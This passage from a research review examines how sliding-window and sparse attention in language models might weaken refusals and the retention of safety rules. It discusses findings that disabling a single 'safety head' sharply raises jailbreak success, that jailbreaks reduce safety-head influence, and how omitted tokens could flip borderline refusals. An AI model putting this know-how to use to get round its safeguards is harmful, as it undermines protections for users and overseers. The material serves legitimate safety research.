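| Window in every other layer | 13.4 | 63.6 |
| Window in every other layer, but only during prefill | 59.2 | 73.2 |

This evidence is about task performance, not refusal, but it separates two problems: the weights don't suit the window, and the model can't reach distant text. Fine-tuning addresses only the first, so the score rose to just 18.8 when every layer used a window. Fine-tuning recovered most of the lost accuracy when the model could also reach the older text, either through full-attention layers or by using full attention while generating text.

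Keeping the first ten tokens raised the original model's score from 3.2 to 16.0, which again shows that sinks can't replace the missing text.

The choice of layers also mattered. The original model scored 59.2 with full attention in the odd-numbered layers and while generating text, but 32.2 with the even-numbered layers instead. Some layers are evidently more important for using distant text. The choice of layers may also affect whether a model keeps following a safety rule far back in its context, though Yu and colleagues didn't test rules.

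Fine-tuning complicates a safety comparison because it changes the weights and might itself alter refusals. Yu and colleagues put these weight changes in small add-on matrices called adapters, which an operator can switch off for prompts that fit inside the window. The original model then answers short prompts and the adapted model answers only long ones, so a refusal test of the adapted model would have to use long prompts.

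Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues show that the effect of a sliding window depends on the type of test. They imposed a window of 64 tokens, including four sinks, on 11 models and recovered 99.0% of the average score on six short benchmarks that compare the probabilities of given answers. (For one model, QwQ-32B, all six scores are identical with and without the window, so the window may not have been active in that run.) When the models had to write solutions to maths problems, the same window reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 75.6% to zero, and a 512-token window reduced it to 41.7%.

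Their retrieval tests show forgetting more directly. With a 256-token window, Llama-3.1-8B found a hidden item in 91.8% of texts about 500 tokens long, but in only 14.6% of those about 4,000 tokens long.

Prefix Sliding, a method from Muennighoff and colleagues, lets the model attend to the whole prompt and the most recent tokens. With a 40-token system instruction, a 60-token task and a 4,096-token window, the model attends to at most 4,196 tokens, however long it reasons. On maths and science problems, the method matched full attention's performance at three times the speed, without any training. A plain sliding window did badly in long reasoning because the problem and the information about available tools fell outside the window.

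Keeping the prompt available to attention should also protect safety rules and the request, much as pinning protects them from eviction. It wouldn't protect the model's earlier reasoning. Some safety training teaches a model to assess a request before it answers, and that assessment would leave the window if the reasoning continued long enough. Muennighoff and colleagues didn't test this or any other safety behaviour.

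*System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* (2026) adds layers that give the model separate, direct access to the system prompt. An 8-billion-parameter model with these layers outperformed a matched control at following instructions and resisting many-shot jailbreaks. Similar layers might keep rules accessible after they leave a sliding window, but they require training, and the benefit depends on where in the model the developer adds them.

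### Choosing tokens at reading time

Sparse attention can keep distant text available, but the model attends to only some of it. Top-k attention keeps the k earlier tokens with the highest scores and applies the softmax only to those. Block-sparse attention divides the text into blocks, estimates each block's importance, and computes full attention only over the selected blocks.

Like eviction, these methods rely on attention being uneven. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) examines whether relying on this unevenness is safe, but uses "safe" to mean accurate on knowledge tasks. Even for accuracy, the highest-scoring tokens aren't always enough. *vAttention* (2025) notes that attention over the exact top-k tokens sometimes fails to reproduce the output of full attention.

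The Chinese company DeepSeek builds top-k selection into its models. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small extra component called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token s for the current token t:

score(t, s) = Σⱼ wₜⱼ × max(0, qₜⱼ · kₛ)

Here kₛ is a short key that the indexer stores for each earlier token, qₜⱼ is the query from indexer head j, and wₜⱼ is the weight of that head. The main attention then reads the highest-scoring tokens, up to 2,048 of them. *IndexCache* (2026) explains that the indexer still has to scan the whole text, but uses low-precision arithmetic that takes little compute.

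Eviction shrinks the cache itself, as *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) notes, whereas this kind of sparse attention makes a new selection from the cache for every new token. Suppose a safety rule is irrelevant to the document the model is processing but relevant to the next request. Eviction might delete the rule while the model processes the document, but sparse attention can skip it then and still select it when the request arrives.

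*CItruS* (Bai, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared the 20 cached tokens that received the most attention from a passage of a document with the 20 that received the most from an instruction. In the middle layers of Mistral 7B, the two sets overlapped by less than 20%. An eviction scheme guided by the document would therefore delete many of the tokens needed to follow the instruction, even if perplexity stayed stable.

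Being able to read a skipped token later helps less with refusal than with finding a fact. If sparse attention skips the rule when the reply starts and selects it 100 tokens later, the model may already be complying.

The loss is also harder to reverse if the software uses sparse attention during prefill. When a prompt token does not attend to part of the earlier text, its activation lacks that information, and so do the keys and values that later layers cache for it. Later tokens can still attend to the skipped text, but the incomplete entries remain in the cache.

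Sparse attention could also miss the harmful words in a jailbreak if the surrounding text attracts more attention. Both explanations for the eviction results assume that it does. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, the model attends to every token in a short jailbreak, so it can't miss the harmful words this way. A test of sparse selection therefore needs a prompt and reply that together exceed the budget.

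### A limit on the error in one head

The effect of leaving out tokens has an exact formula for a single attention head. Let ε be the share of attention that the omitted tokens would have received. Let μ_kept and μ_omitted be the attention-weighted averages of the value vectors in the two groups. With full attention, the head's output is

(1 − ε) × μ_kept + ε × μ_omitted.

After the omission, the softmax scales the remaining weights up to one, and the output is μ_kept. The difference between the two outputs is

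ε × (μ_omitted − μ_kept).

Neither average can be longer than the longest value vector, so

shift in the output ≤ 2ε × max‖v‖.

*A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proves both results for top-k attention. The derivation doesn't depend on how the software chose the tokens, so the bound also covers sliding windows and blocks. *POEM* (Wu, Dang and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for any set of omitted blocks.

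If the omitted tokens held 1% of the attention and the longest value vector had a length of 10, the output would move by at most 0.2. The actual shift could be much smaller. It would be zero if the omitted and kept tokens had the same average value vector, even if the omitted tokens held half the attention.

Attention share alone is a poor guide to which blocks a model can skip. Wu and colleagues found that the distance between a block's output and the whole head's output varied more than twentyfold among blocks with similar attention shares. For example, a few harmful words in a long harmless text might have a small share of the attention but unusual values. However, taking this distance into account when choosing blocks reduced the error in Qwen3-8B's final token scores by only about 4%, from 2.86 to 2.74.

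A shift within the bound could still flip a narrow refusal. Suppose the model refuses when its activation passes a threshold along the refusal direction, and one request passes it by 0.15. If an omission moved the activation 0.2 in exactly the opposite direction, it would fall 0.05 below the threshold and the model would comply. With the same shift, the model would still refuse a request that had passed the threshold by 0.3.

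The bound limits the size of the shift but not its direction, so it doesn't prove that such a flip will happen. One head's output in Llama-3.1-8B has 128 dimensions, so a random shift of length 0.2 would typically move the activation only about 0.02 along any given direction. It would be as likely to strengthen the refusal as to weaken it.

A small bound also doesn't prove that the model is safe. It applies to one head with unchanged inputs, whereas Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of 32 layers. Errors in early layers change the inputs to later heads, and small shifts can add up or cancel out. Wu and colleagues estimate how sensitive the model's predictions are to each head and omit less in the more sensitive heads. Their method nearly matched the accuracy of full attention on long-context benchmarks. A natural way to adapt it to refusal would be to measure the sensitivity on harmful requests.

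### When skipped text changes an answer

Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026) come closer to a behavioural test in *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. They imposed block-sparse attention on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each and examined which parts of a prompt influenced the answer. The models retrieved stored values and checked scientific claims, but were not tested on harmful requests.

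In one experiment, researchers forced the models to read either the block with the right evidence or one with wrong evidence. Reading the wrong evidence favoured the wrong answer in 13 of 16 combinations of model, task and compression level, by up to 2.08 logits (units of log-odds). This confirms, as expected, that the choice of blocks can affect the answer.

A second experiment compared sparse attention with full attention. Each prompt contained three short texts, one with the correct answer, one with a wrong answer and one with only filler. The researchers measured how strongly the wrong answer influenced the model with sparse attention, then subtracted its influence with full attention. For Qwen3-8B on the retrieval task, the wrong answer had less influence than with full attention at mild compression (−0.31 logits) and more at strong compression (+0.93). For Llama-3.1-8B on the same task,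 it had less influence at both levels (−0.73 and −0.60).

These opposite effects cancelled out when Ren and colleagues pooled the results, and none of the three pooled tests showed a significant change. A refusal rate could also stay stable because opposite changes cancel out.

A shift of 0.93 logits from refusing toward complying would lower a 60% chance of refusal to 37%, but a 99.9% chance only to 99.7%. If sparse attention caused such a shift, it could affect many borderline requests while barely changing the refusal rate on blatant ones. Nobody has shown that it shifts refusals by this much.

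### Attention heads that carry safety behaviour

Refusal may be more vulnerable than other behaviour if only a few attention heads detect harmful requests. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, looked for such heads in Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B. They disabled one head at a time and measured how much the predicted response to each harmful request changed.

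To disable a head, the researchers shrank its query or key matrix almost to zero. All its attention scores then become nearly equal, and the head spreads its attention evenly over the earlier tokens. When they did this to the most influential head, which holds about 0.006% of the model's parameters, the average attack success rate rose from 4% to 64% in Llama 2 and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna.

Zhou and colleagues chose the most influential head separately for each request, so these figures don't mean that one fixed head controls refusal. But when they chose one head for a whole set of harmful requests, disabling it raised the attack success rate to as much as 72%.

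Shrinking a head's values, which weakens its output but leaves its choice of tokens intact, had a smaller effect on safety. Which tokens these heads attend to therefore seems to matter more than how strongly they contribute. A head that attends to the wrong tokens still adds something to the activations, and that may do more harm than adding almost nothing.

This suggests that a window could weaken refusal by excluding the words a safety head normally attends to, so that the head has to spread its attention over other tokens. Zhou and colleagues' result applies less directly to top-k attention, because top-k keeps the tokens with the highest scores, whereas they removed the differences between scores. A safety head that focuses on a few harmful words might lose almost nothing under top-k. The risk is greater if the head collects weak evidence from many tokens, or if the indexer ranks tokens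 differently from the head. DeepSeek's indexer selects one set of tokens for a whole layer, so it could leave out tokens that matter to only one head.

Newer work supports different roles in refusal for attention and the feed-forward sublayers (MLPs), which process each token separately. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) proposes that attention recognizes harm and the MLPs then produce the refusal, mostly in late layers and at the start of the answer. Restoring the later MLPs after disturbing attention undid part of the disturbance's effect, which supports this pathway. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) finds that MLPs push towards refusal for harmful and harmless requests alike, while attention accounts for most of the difference between them. If so, a model that skipped the harmful words could lose the signal that distinguishes the request from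 a harmless one. None of these experiments used sliding windows or sparse attention, so their link to refusal here is an inference.

Jailbreaks may already exploit the concentration of safety behaviour in a few attention heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that several types of jailbreak reduced the combined influence of the eight most important safety heads in Llama 2. The paper argues for spreading safety behaviour over more heads. That might also make refusal more robust to skipped tokens, but only if the additional heads don't all depend on the same tokens.

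### Models trained with windows or sparse attention

The mismatch that Yu and colleagues measured arises when a sliding window is imposed on a model trained without one. Models such as Gemma 2 and gpt-oss avoid it because they were trained with sliding windows. Both also have full-attention layers, which can still attend directly to a system prompt that has fallen outside the windows.

Cabannes and colleagues trained models that combine sliding-window layers with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size summary of the whole text forward. Models trained with 2,048-token windows recalled distant facts less well than models trained with shorter windows. The researchers think that long windows let a model solve most training examples without its long-term memory, so it never learns to use that memory well. They report a similar pattern in models that alternate sliding-window layers with full-attention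 layers. Training with a larger window might therefore make a model worse at remembering a rule from much earlier in the text.

Models trained with sliding windows can clearly still refuse strongly. In the prefilling tests by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, gpt-oss was one of the models that refused nearly all plain harmful requests. Cabannes and colleagues give OpenAI's window size as 128 tokens, so even a fairly short conversation can exceed it. Gemma-2-9B also refused most of the prompts in Xu and colleagues' layer scan, but those prompts may have fitted inside its windows.

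Such results don't show how the windows affect refusals, because the models differ in many ways besides attention. A model with sliding windows might refuse more often than a full-attention model because its developer gave it more refusal training, even if the windows made its refusals less reliable in long conversations.

DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison because, according to its paper, V3.2 differs in architecture from V3.1-Terminus only in its sparse attention, and the earlier V3.2-Exp has the same architecture as V3.2. DeepSeek first trained only the indexer to imitate the full-attention pattern, then trained the whole model with attention limited to the 2,048 tokens the indexer ranked highest. *LiteTopK* (2026) classes the result as natively trained sparse attention, rather than a method that an operator can add without training.

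Even so, V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp are only nearly matched. Yu and colleagues put the additional training at almost a trillion tokens, which could have changed refusals regardless of the attention method. Standard safety scores would be particularly hard to interpret, because V3.2-Exp selects every token when a prompt and its reply total fewer than 2,048. Any systematic difference on such prompts would have to come from the changed weights, not from skipped text.

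Newer DeepSeek models combine more approximations than older ones. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes V4-Flash as having 41 layers that can read distant text. In 21 of them, an indexer selects up to 512 entries, while the other 20 read a version of the cache compressed by a factor of 128. In those 20 layers, the 56-word secrecy rule from the eviction study would take up at most one or two entries. DeepSeek trained the model to work this way, so results from imposing merging on a model that wasn't trained for it don't carry over directly. A comparison of V4-Flash with an older model couldn't separate the effect of selection from that of compression.

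A test within a single model would avoid many of these problems. For a model with a window in every layer, the tester could place the same safety rule just inside and just outside the window by adding a little harmless filler. For top-k attention, the tester could use prompts slightly shorter and slightly longer than the selection budget. A sudden change in refusals at either boundary would suggest that the attention restriction caused it. Running the same prompts on a full-attention model would show how much of the change comes from the extra filler alone.
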